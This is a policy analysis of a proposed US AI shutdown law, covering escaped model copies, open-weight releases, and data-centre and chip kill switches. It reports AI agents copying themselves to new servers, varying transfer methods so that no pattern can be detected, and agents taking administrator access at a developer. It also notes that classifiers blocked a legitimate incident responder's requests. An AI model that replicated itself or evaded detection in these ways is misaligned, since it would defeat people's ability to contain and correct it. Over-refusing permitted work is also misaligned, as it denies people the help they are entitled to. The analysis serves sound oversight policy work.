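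The other difference is speed, as each replication in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes. The transfer leaves signs, such as a large movement of data and unusual activity on the accelerators, but companies that work with AI routinely move large models and start new servers. The agents also used several methods of transfer and set up each copy differently, so there was no fixed pattern to search for. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one new copy an hour, the first server alone could make 240 copies in that time, if it could find enough targets.

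### Options of last resort

If an escaped model spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, governments might consider much more drastic steps. Vermeer (2025) examined three of these in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the think tank RAND. All three could have global reach, and the United States might carry out any of them alone at short notice. He concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

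The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The military would detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground to induce damaging voltages in electronics below. Vermeer estimates that one detonation produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. Even then, the chips might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to about a tenth, and large computing facilities may well have similar shielding. The pulse would badly damage the power grid, which might cut off the AI's electricity but would also severely hinder the people fighting it. The detonations would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond in kind.

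A global internet shutdown would try to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer looked at three ways to do it:

- Withdrawing routes. The largest network companies tell other networks how to reach each part of the internet, and if they all withdrew this information at once, nearly all of it would become unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, so Washington could not order them to do so.
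- Disabling the domain name system, which translates names like those of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. This makes it the most practical of the three, but other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. A capable AI could also store the numerical addresses and not need the names.
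- Cutting physical connections. The 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of undersea cables carry most traffic. There are more than a thousand exchange points and 600 cables in all, besides satellites and private links, so some traffic would always get through.

All of these would disrupt banking, public safety and other services that depend on the internet. They would contain the AI without removing it, and responders would have to search for the copies without internet access.

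Vermeer's third option is specialised software. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would spread to the same machines as the rogue AI and use up their computing power. Another would hunt for the AI and delete it. He considers these relatively more likely to work but highly speculative. A hunter would have an advantage because its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find its own hardware. But a hunter independent enough to beat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control. The best hunter available might be the original model, still running at its developer, in which case a full shutdown order would prevent the defenders from using it.

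Vermeer assumes an extreme case, in which an AI is spreading worldwide and can survive without people to maintain its machines. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. If a single copy had escaped to a rented server in Finland, calling the hosting company would work better than any of his three options. His results are a good reason to call early, while there are still few copies.

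The caller would need to know whom to call and about what. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants, acting as senior US national security officials, responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the source of the attack emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. An escaped copy attacks from hacked or rented machines, so the source address points to another victim or a cloud company rather than the developer.

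### What the developer can still contribute

An emergency order would stop the original model but not the escaped copy. The order could still be useful if agents inside the company helped with the escape, or if the original is likely to cause another escape. As with copies on customers' systems, DHS should limit the order to machines the company can reach. Otherwise, the company could not truthfully confirm that it had complied.

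The duty to preserve weights and telemetry is more useful here than the shutdown. Telemetry from the developer's network may show when the weights left, how much data went out and which credentials the model used. It may also show which address received the files, which will be the best lead responders have.

The developer can use the preserved weights to produce signatures that help others recognise a copy. The simplest is a hash, a short code calculated from a file, which a cloud company can compare with the hashes of files in its storage. A hash reliably identifies an exact copy, but it changes if even one weight does, and rounding the weights to half a byte each changes all of them. A more robust method is to ask a suspected copy a set of questions and compare its answers with the original's. This works only if responders can get the copy to reply. Someone also has to run the original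 to get its answers, which is another reason for DHS to allow some inference after a shutdown.

The draft doesn't require anyone to distribute such signatures. It exempts non-public information submitted by companies from freedom-of-information requests, which may make companies more willing to hand over details of their models. But a cloud company in Finland can't use a hash that DHS doesn't share. CISA already shares technical details of ordinary cyberattacks with companies and allied governments, and it could share signatures through the same channels.

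Security executives who commented on the bill worried mostly about finding the copies. TJ Marlin, head of the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, supports such a law in principle. But in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, he said that "detection is the real bottleneck", that criminals can run open or foreign copies "no US order can reach", and that the bill therefore "controls providers, not crime". Kory Daniels of the security company LevelBlue called a kill switch "only one piece of the puzzle" and wanted security teams to detect and respond at machine speed. Both men sell security services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the July timeline supports it.

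A report filed at the bill's 15-day deadline would do little to contain an escape, though it would help prevent the next one. In 15 days, a 10-gigabit connection could carry the terabyte about 1,600 times, but the spread from copy to copy matters more than repeated transfers. If every copy made one more copy each hour, there would be 1,024 after ten hours, needing about 8,000 large accelerators. In practice, the copies would run out of servers to break into long before reaching that number, and long before the fifteenth day.

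Moran, the Kill Switch Act's Republican sponsor, has also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers seven days to notify the Commerce Department, rather than fifteen. That is still long enough for about 750 transfers of the weights. PYMNTS reports that attempts by a model to evade human oversight would count as incidents, so a company might have to report before any weights had left. The department would have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious cases.

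Other laws require faster reporting of some incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models also sets a limit of 15 days, but cuts it to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure directed CISA to require reports within 72 hours. Even 24 hours is a long time when a model has escaped, so the developer should telephone CISA and the receiving host within the first hour with whatever it knows, and write the full report later. CISA probably couldn't shorten H.R. 9917's 15-day limit by rule, because the limit is set in the statute, but it could recommend an earlier call in its voluntary standards.

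The draft also seems to omit theft, the most familiar way for weights to get out. A model that copied itself out would clearly count as a loss of control. But when a spy or a disgruntled employee steals the weights, the model has done nothing, and the theft alone fits none of the descriptions of a covered incident. The company would have no duty under this bill to report it, and DHS could not issue an emergency order until the stolen copy had caused enough harm or behaved in one of the listed ways. Theft of weights could be added to the definition in one line.

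## Models whose weights anyone can download

Some companies publish their models' weights, so no one has to steal them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without an account and change it. The publisher controls the copies on its own machines, but not the copies other people have downloaded.

Three companies released large open-weight models in the autumn of 2026. Mistral, a Paris company, published Large 4 on 29 October. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 5 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Amazon published Ergo, a model for programming and agents, on 1 December. The details of Ergo below come from *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026), and those of Large 4 come from *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).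 The number of weights in Kimi comes from Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Kimi's file size and hardware requirements are estimates that assume half a byte per weight.

| | Ergo | Large 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.1 trillion | About 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Compressed files | 626 gigabytes | About 500 gigabytes or more | About 1.4 terabytes |
| Hardware | Four Nvidia GB300 or eight B200 chips | Four B200 or B300 chips | One server with eight of the largest-memory chips |
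| Licence | Amazon's own; allows commercial use, but larger companies that sell access need a separate contract | An adapted MIT licence; free until a company sells hosting of the model | Moonshot's own |

None of these models will run on a home computer, but a university or a medium-sized business can rent the hardware to run them. No one could tell from download counts how many copies exist, because anyone with the files can copy them again without Hugging Face knowing.

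### What a publisher can still do

Amazon sells access to Ergo through Bedrock, its own hosting service, alongside the free download (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). If Amazon discovered a dangerous flaw in Ergo, it could quickly remove the model from Bedrock, much as Fable 5 was withdrawn in June, but without having to ask a partner for help. Removing it might affect most of Ergo's users, since few people have eight B200 GPUs to run it themselves.

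Amazon could then delete the files from Hugging Face, but this would only stop new downloads from that page. The 626 gigabytes take a little over eight minutes to download over a 10-gigabit connection. Anyone who already had the files could upload them again under another name, to a site in another country, or to a file-sharing network with no operator to ask for their removal.

Withdrawing the licence would mostly affect users who try to comply with licences, such as a bank, whose lawyers would probably advise it to stop using Ergo. But Amazon may not be able to end the licence of a customer who has kept to its terms. That depends on the contract and on which country's law applies, and Cornelißen points out that the licence specifies neither a governing law nor a court. Amazon would also have to find out who had a copy.

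Ergo's release suggests that a licence alone can't stop people from bypassing a model's safeguards. Ergo's licence forbids users from doing so deliberately, but on 2 December, the day after the release, Cornelißen reported that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face.

Amazon could ask Hugging Face to remove those versions and ask other hosting companies to stop selling access to Ergo. The licence is more useful with the hosting companies, because a company that sells access to Ergo needs a separate contract with Amazon if it and its affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue from all their businesses over twelve months. Amazon should therefore know who the larger hosts are, and it could require them in each contract to stop on request. Mistral's restriction on selling hosting could serve the same purpose, though both rules seem designed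 to protect the publishers' own hosting businesses.

Cloud companies that only rent out servers are harder to enlist. They usually don't know which model a customer is running, and the customer may encrypt the disk. To find copies of Ergo, they would have to inspect machines they normally promise not to look into.

Even if everybody cooperated, a copy on someone's own server would keep running. The page where Amazon publishes the files includes instructions for loading the model in a few lines of code, and once the files are on the machine, the model needs no further contact with Amazon or Hugging Face. The methods that might control a closed model on a customer's system don't work here. An expiring licence file or a remote shutdown channel depends on software that blocks loading without permission, and anyone with readable weights can load them with different software.

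Modified copies are also harder to recognise, because their files no longer match the originals. Amazon could publish a corrected version of Ergo but could not install it on anyone's machine, and people who wanted the flaw would keep the old version.

A recall would probably greatly reduce the number of users, because most would lose their hosting provider or stop on their lawyers' advice. It would do very little to stop the few who intended harm, so its usefulness depends on the danger. If Ergo gave bad medical advice, a recall would prevent most of the damage, but if it helped people build a weapon, the main danger would come from the users who remained.

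### The weeks before publication

A publisher can shut an open-weight model down completely only before it publishes the weights. Mistral began offering Large 4 through its own API on 6 October and published the weights 23 days later. During that time it could have cut off every outside user at its gateway. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the company planned this as a testing period with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about two weeks after launching it. Amazon announced Ergo and published its weights on the same day, so the public had no such period to find faults.

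Mistral and Moonshot took precautions against misuse before publication. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of the malicious cyber requests in three public sets of test prompts, the highest rate among the open models it measured. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot reduced the hacking data used for its model.

Moonshot's measure should last longer than training a model to refuse. A user can train a model to stop refusing, as the altered versions of Ergo suggest, but would have to teach it a skill it never learned. However, the previous model, Kimi K3, is also open-weight, so anyone who wants the skills Moonshot held back may find them there.

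One of the more practical options for Congress on open weights would be to require publishers to offer a model only as a hosted service for a minimum period before releasing its weights. Testers would have a few weeks to find a serious problem while the publisher could still act on it. However, the requirement would delay useful releases, and it wouldn't help with a flaw that took six months to find.

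### Whom DHS could order to act

The U.S. House draft of H.R. 9917 has no exemption for open-weight models. A company is a covered entity only if it meets the revenue test, operates a covered technology, and offers that technology to third parties through a programming interface, "hosted service, or other similar mechanism".

Publishing weights alone probably does not bring a company under the Act. When a user downloads a model, the publisher runs nothing on the user's behalf, so a download is quite unlike an interface or a hosted service. DHS could argue that a website hosting the files is a "similar mechanism", but a free download earns no revenue. Licence fees from large hosts would presumably count as revenue, so a very successful publisher might meet the revenue test without selling access itself.

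| Company or person | What DHS could order under the draft | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher that also sells hosted access, such as Amazon with Ergo | Stop its own hosting, if the model and the company meet the cost and revenue tests | Downloaded copies and other hosts |
| Publisher that only posts the weights | Probably nothing | Every copy |
| Host that earns at least $500 million from someone else's model | Stop its own hosting | Downloaded copies and other hosts |
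| Smaller host | Nothing | Every copy |
| Website that only stores the files | Probably nothing | Every copy |
| User who runs a copy and does not sell access | Nothing | Every copy |

Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. That is probably right about downloaded copies but too broad for hosted ones. If Amazon and Ergo met the bill's tests, DHS could order Amazon to stop serving Ergo on Bedrock, just as it could order Anthropic to stop serving Fable.

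The timing of the revenue test could delay this. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, so it would have to sell about 125 trillion tokens of each type to earn $500 million from Ergo. If the test applies to each model separately, Ergo's one month on sale in 2026 is unlikely to bring in that much, and Amazon would have no duties for it before January 2028. If revenue from a company's other covered models also counts, the duties could start much sooner.

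Some open-weight models may be too cheap for the bill to cover. Franzen reports that Mistral trained Large 4 for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. That is about 5.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $29 million at $5 each. The hourly price would have to reach about $17 for the bill to cover the model. Three more weeks of training before publication would not raise the cost enough, so Large 4 is probably outside the bill unless the government also counts Mistral's experiments and other development work.

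The definition more easily covers companies that host other companies' models, because a covered entity must operate the technology but need not have developed it. A cloud company that earned $500 million a year from hosting Kimi K3.1 Pro would seem to qualify. It might object that it only has to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity" and that Kimi belongs to Moonshot, but this objection looks weak because the definition depends on who runs and sells the model.

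The revenue floor is a bigger problem because any number of companies can sell access to an open model, whereas a closed model's developer usually collects much of the revenue. If ten unrelated hosts each earned $100 million a year from Kimi, the model would bring in $1 billion a year, but none of them would be a covered entity on the basis of that revenue. DHS would have nobody to send an order to, even though all ten could stop the model on their own machines in minutes.

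The exemption for non-commercial use leaves another gap. A company that let people use its model only for academic research would have no duties for it, even if the weights leaked the next week, as those of Meta's LLaMA did in 2023. The draft bases the exemption on the model's intended use, but a downloaded copy works equally well for other uses.

Moonshot's location affects enforcement more than it affects whether the company meets the definition. The draft isn't limited to American companies, and it lets DHS investigate abroad "consistent with applicable law". But a Chinese company with few American assets could ignore a fine, and DHS could reach only American hosts that were large enough.

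Other American laws could help somewhat with hosts of these models but would do little about downloaded copies. The export controls that Commerce used against Fable are poorly suited to published weights, because US export rules generally exclude technology that is already public. A January 2025 rule on model weights, which the Trump administration dropped that May, also exempted published weights.

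The Commerce Department can restrict foreign technology on national security grounds. In 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. A similar order might stop American companies from offering Kimi. CNBC reported in August that officials and AI leaders were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. But antivirus software loses much of its value without updates, while a downloaded model keeps working as well as before. Forbidding Americans to post the files would also raise free-speech questions, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Weights might get less protection because people cannot read them the way they read code.

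The draft's wording could matter more than any of this. As with closed models on customers' systems, it does not limit the duty to stop inference to a company's own machines, and Amazon cannot stop inference on copies that strangers have downloaded. On a literal reading, a covered entity would break the law as soon as it published a covered model's weights. That would ban open releases by the largest American companies, while Moonshot could continue publishing its weights. Lieu's comments to CNBC suggest that he doesn't intend this, but the text doesn't rule it out.

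Because CISA must consider how companies make their weights available, it could use its first rule to limit the duty to copies that a company or its hosting partners run. It could instead extend the duty to publishers, because it must also consider national security capabilities. A publisher planning a release would probably prefer the statute to specify whether the duty covers publishers.

### How California dealt with the same problem

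California's legislature faced this question in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on frontier models by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. The version he introduced that February covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or models of similar ability. It generally required developers to build the capability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly before they trained such a model. The bill defined this as stopping the model, including all copies and derivatives, from operating on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person".

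The phrase did not specify which person. Developers of open models feared that they would have to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers, which would have made publishing weights impossible. The phrase could also be read more narrowly, as making each developer responsible only for copies on its own machines, but a company deciding whether to publish a model could hardly rely on that reading.

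Wiener accepted amendments to settle the point. The final version limited a full shutdown to the training of a covered model and to covered models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so developers did not have to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The final bill also added a cost threshold of $100 million, the same as in H.R. 9917. It valued the computing at average cloud prices when training began, whereas H.R. 9917 doesn't set a date for calculating the cost.

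In August 2024, after Wiener had narrowed the duty, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still objected in Fortune that the kill switch would discourage people from building on open models, because they would worry that the programs they had downloaded might disappear. By then the amended text did not require anyone to disable a downloaded copy. Developers had a better reason to object to the rest of the bill. It still required them to take reasonable care that their models, and most modified versions of them, did not cause catastrophic harm, even though a publisher can't supervise every modification.

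Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the opponents. The dispute was mostly about future models. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model Meta had published by that summer, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under the threshold.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to H.R. 9917. Newsom did not base the veto on the shutdown duty or on open models. California's 2025 law on frontier models has no shutdown duty.

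Nobody has tested the amended wording in practice, but Congress could use it. A sentence limiting H.R. 9917's duty to copies under a company's control would protect open releases. It would also settle whether the duty covers closed models on customers' isolated systems.

### Whether the bill should leave open models alone

Critics of the bill can fairly say that it regulates the models that are easiest to stop. A developer can already switch off a hosted model, but the criminals TJ Marlin describes, who use open or foreign copies, would carry on. The bill's defenders answer that the most capable models are closed, so shutting those down matters most. The benchmark results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, in which higher scores are better, partly support both arguments.

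| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Opus 4.8 (closed, older) | Fable 5.2 (closed, current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public coding tasks | 74.2 | 77.9 | 60.1 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, public tasks in a terminal | 46.2 | 63.3 | 20.8 | 65.2 |
| AI SWE, Amazon's private coding tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 40.8 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, Amazon's private long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 5.7 | 72.6 |

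The gap is small or absent on the public tests and very large on the long private ones. Amazon had an interest in making Ergo look good and none in flattering Anthropic's model, so the closed model's lead is fairly believable. Long tasks also give an agent the most time to do something its operator did not intend. On this evidence, the defenders are right about where the greatest danger of losing control lies today.

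That advantage may not last long. In June, when Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request, Opus 4.8 answered instead. By December, anyone could download a model that beat Opus 4.8 on all four tests. Coding tests don't measure every dangerous skill, but if open models stay this close behind, a shutdown order against a closed model would delay others' access to the same abilities by months rather than prevent it.

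Lieu argued on CNBC that the advanced closed models were the ones already hacking other companies. CNBC reported that models from Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI's, had hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests. But this evidence is biased towards closed models, because their developers keep records and can recognise their own agents afterwards. If an agent running on a downloaded copy of Kimi broke into a company, the victim might never learn which model was responsible. Hugging Face did not know at first whether its attacker was using a closed model or an open one.

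Hugging Face also relied on an open model to investigate the attack. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account. Its staff first sent the attack logs to commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines, which helped them work out what had happened.

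This is a good argument against restricting open models, though the obstacle was a set of classifiers rather than a shutdown. An emergency order could also cut defenders off from a hosted model, but a copy on their own servers would keep working. Hospitals and power companies could also run their own copy as a backup, if they can afford the hardware.

Willison concludes that American restrictions may make people less safe, because Chinese open models appear to have none and users could probably train away any that exist. He is probably right about the training, but the Chinese models do have some restrictions. In Mistral's tests of harmful cyber requests, Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 refused 87% and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 51%. The prompts were written to be plainly harmful, so a model could refuse most of them and still help Hugging Face read its logs.

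Critics also warn that a kill switch will push customers towards foreign open models. Publishers such as Mistral already advertise independence, promising customers the power to "own, customize, and control" their AI, and a company that lost Fable overnight in June has reason to want that control. But that loss had already worried customers, and the bill would add only so much to their worry. Customers who want a model that Washington cannot switch off can also now download an American one. The bill would favour foreign models more if its shutdown duty stopped Amazon and other large American companies from publishing weights, which is a strong reason to fix the wording.

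Lieu called open weights a "difficult problem" because people can change the models however they like after release. He did not rule out making open weights "part of the alert system" later. Publishers could, however, meet a duty to report. Amazon cannot shut down a stranger's copy of Ergo, but it could tell CISA within a day that it had found a dangerous flaw, and CISA could warn the hosts and the likely victims.

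## Shutting down data centres and chips

Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but every copy still needs chips and electricity. Some proposals would therefore build the shutdown mechanism into data centres or chips. The order would go to whoever runs the machines, and it could work even if nobody knew who had trained the model.

Orders under H.R. 9917 instead go to companies that sell access to a covered model. The closest legislative attempt to put a shutdown switch in data centres is British.

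### Britain's "last-resort" clause

In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services from cyberattacks. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that eleven MPs and the campaign group Control AI backed the plan. The proposal's text is in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the record of the Commons debate on 16 June.

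The clause would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise the network of an essential service or another regulated company, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The regulations would have to make data centre operators:

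- install the equipment needed to carry out an order;
- provide a secure channel for receiving it;
- hold regular emergency exercises;
- report the incident and fix its cause before restarting.

The British clause is better on preparation, since the American draft has no drills, no dedicated channel and no test for restarting, but the British definition of an emergency is weaker. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones as wanting to halt a runaway system "before it can compromise" critical infrastructure. But the clause applies only once some regulated network has been compromised, so the minister could act early only if the first network compromised was a less important one.

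Control AI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the power would also help if somebody were developing superintelligent AI in Britain. Sobel's version mostly wouldn't help in that case, because it requires the AI system behind the emergency to be available to a substantial number of people in the country or to essential services. It wouldn't cover a research model like the one behind OpenAI's July incident.

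UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 21 August, includes a revised clause that Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed in the House of Lords. The clause closes that gap by covering any AI system operating from a data centre, and it extends the duties to companies that deploy AI on a large scale. It also adds prison terms of up to two years for failing to comply.

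Both versions make it an offence to fail to meet the requirements on equipment, channels, drills and restarting, but neither clearly makes it an offence to ignore a shutdown order. The regulations could add a duty to obey, but the clause does not require them to. If ministers suspect an offence, the regulations may let them close the premises or turn the systems off themselves. Computer Weekly reports that operators would get as much notice as possible and could go to the High Court, but in the text, the written notice comes after ministers have acted.

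On 11 September the government rejected the idea. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). A spokesperson argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report reposted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The BBC thought the clause was unlikely to become law because the government opposed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that such a switch "will do little to protect you" from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

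That objection is strong for Britain, which mostly uses models that American companies develop and can serve from abroad. It is much weaker for the United States, where the developers and many of their machines are. It also doesn't apply to the simplest case the clause covers, an attack by an AI system running in a British data centre, because switching off the machines there would stop that part of the attack.

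The government hasn't ruled out milder powers either. A week before the rejection, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that blocking access achieves little. In October the AI minister announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving agents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government then tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the new clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

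### What happens when a data centre switches off

An operator can stop a model at a data centre in three ways.

| What the operator cuts | Effect on the model | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the scheduler | The chosen copies stop | Little, if the operator can identify the right jobs |
| Network connection | Copies stay loaded but cannot reach anything outside | Every service that shares the connection |
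| Power | Everything stops, and the contents of memory are lost | Every service on the same supply |

The scheduler is the most precise of these, but customers that rent whole servers often run their own, which the data centre's operator can't use. Cutting the network is probably the best first step in an emergency, as it is with an escaped copy.

Data centres are designed to survive a power failure, so if somebody disconnects the site from the grid, batteries take over at once and diesel generators soon follow. To cut power to the servers, the operator has to open the breakers between them and the backup supply, and should leave the cooling on while the chips cool down. A team that had never practised this could easily cut the wrong supply first, which is a good argument for the drills in Sobel's clause.

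Shutting down very large sites suddenly can also disrupt the grid. A 2025 survey of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues listed xAI's Colossus in Memphis as the largest, with about 200,000 chips and a power demand of about 300 megawatts, and the biggest sites have grown since. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power together. The grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand within moments, and its operators had to intervene to keep the voltage from rising too far. An order to shut down several large clusters should therefore let them reduce their load in steps, unless the danger is too urgent.

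The effect of shutting down one site depends on whether it is used for training or inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results constantly, so losing a site halts the run until engineers restart it from the last saved checkpoint. Inference is much more resilient because each loaded copy of a model works separately, and large companies set up their gateways to send requests to another site when one fails. If spare copies are already loaded there, customers might notice only a short delay.

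If the weights aren't already loaded, the delay is still small, because a server with a storage connection of 100 gigabits a second can read a terabyte of weights in 80 seconds. A copy of a trillion-weight model fits on two servers with sixteen H100 chips in total, so a site with 200,000 such chips could hold 12,500 copies. Restarting all of them elsewhere would take another huge site, but two servers would be enough to restart one. An order to shut down one building might therefore only move the model elsewhere, and the government would need to send orders to every site that had the weights.

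A data centre that runs only AI is much easier to shut down than one that also hosts other services. In the June debate, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, said that Amazon and Microsoft together have 70 to 80% of Britain's public cloud market. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, said that about 55% of central government organisations keep more than 60% of their systems in the cloud. If a dangerous model shared a building with those systems, cutting the power could cause the large-scale disruption to essential services that the clause counts as a catastrophic risk, but the clause doesn't require the minister to consider this.

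Small sites could escape regulation. The British bill regulates data centres above set power thresholds, and Kidron proposed letting the regulator add important smaller ones. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, so a hundred such servers draw about a megawatt. An open or stolen model could run in a server room that no regulator had listed.

A switch in the building is most useful when software controls have failed. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to some of its research machines. If agents had used such access to lock out staff, someone could still have stopped them with a manual breaker, which needs no password. A breaker controlled over the company's network would not offer the same protection.

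### What is ready and what isn't

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that governments would need to stop dangerous AI work of every kind. All three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They rate the technological readiness of 15 measures as high, meaning that no technological hurdle remains. They rate 12 as medium, meaning that putting them into practice needs significant effort, and eight as low because they lack even a working prototype.

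The table gives the measures most relevant to a shutdown. The last column is an estimate and does not come from the paper.

| Measure | Readiness in 2025 | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Track chip shipments | High | Chip makers and distributors, including those abroad |
| Inspect and monitor data centres | High | Local operators, or foreign governments for sites abroad |
| Monitor or restrict computing at the data centre, including kill switches for chips | High | The same |
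| Concentrate AI chips in registered data centres | Medium | Chip owners, and other countries if the aim is a global halt |
| Control chipmaking equipment and materials | Medium | Mainly the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan |
| Secure model weights against theft | Medium | Developers and their cloud partners |
| Track location through the chip's hardware | Low | Chip makers, and owners who must not tamper with the chips |
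| Limit use through the chip's hardware | Low | The same |
| Build models that run only on particular hardware | Low | Developers |

A high rating doesn't mean that a measure is easy to adopt, since espionage and tracking the movements of AI researchers are also rated high because governments already know how to do both. By these ratings, the government could inspect American data centres and make them install shutdown controls without waiting for new technology or a treaty, but H.R. 9917 doesn't require inspections or shutdown controls.

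The paper is mainly about a much longer halt, which would depend heavily on other countries. One of its plans starts with an emergency shutdown after substantial harm, followed by worldwide monitoring of computing. Another would pause the production of advanced chips. Barnett and colleagues think a country could impose that pause alone as a last resort, but it would not stop models already running on existing chips.

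The start date for chip controls matters because the supply of AI chips is expected to grow quickly. The paper cites a forecast that AI computing would grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip had a control from the start of such a period, controlled chips would provide about 90% of all AI computing by the end. That would seriously limit training of the largest models, but the remaining 10% could still run an enormous number of copies of an existing model.

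For emergencies, the paper lists ways to find a rogue AI's hardware, for example through its network address, and identity checks to stop it from renting servers or opening accounts. It also proposes circuit breakers for systems an AI might disrupt, such as stock markets and power grids. These would limit the damage even if nobody could find the attacker. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" while a model remains in data centres, but they don't know whether it is possible once the model has spread to personal computers. They suggest research into last resorts for that case, some of which RAND found unreliable.

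### Location checks and licences inside the chip

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key it contains and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the key or placing another authorised chip near the server.

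This shows the government roughly where a chip is, which would help it find a host to call. It doesn't show which model the chip is running, and it can't switch anything off.

An operating licence can stop a chip from working. The chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, would let it run only with a signed licence that covers a fixed period or amount of work. This resembles the expiring licences for models on customers' systems, but a user can't get round it by loading the weights with different software, so it would also work on stolen and open-weight models. However, the chip would stop all work when its licence expired, so a government that wanted to stop one model would also stop everything else on the same chips.

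Nvidia makes most of the world's AI accelerators. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments would exploit them. He cited the Clipper Chip, as CyberScoop did a year later when it criticised H.R. 9917. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this publicly, since Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier over alleged backdoors in chips it sold in China.

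Supporters of chip-level controls had already answered part of Nvidia's objection. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued that such controls don't require secret monitoring of users or insecure backdoors. James Petrie and colleagues have proposed designs that outsiders could inspect. These are good replies to the charge of secrecy, but they don't remove the danger in a licence. Whoever holds the signing key can still stop many chips by refusing renewals, and an attacker could do the same by disrupting the renewal system. Nvidia's objection is much weaker against a location check, which can't disable the chip.

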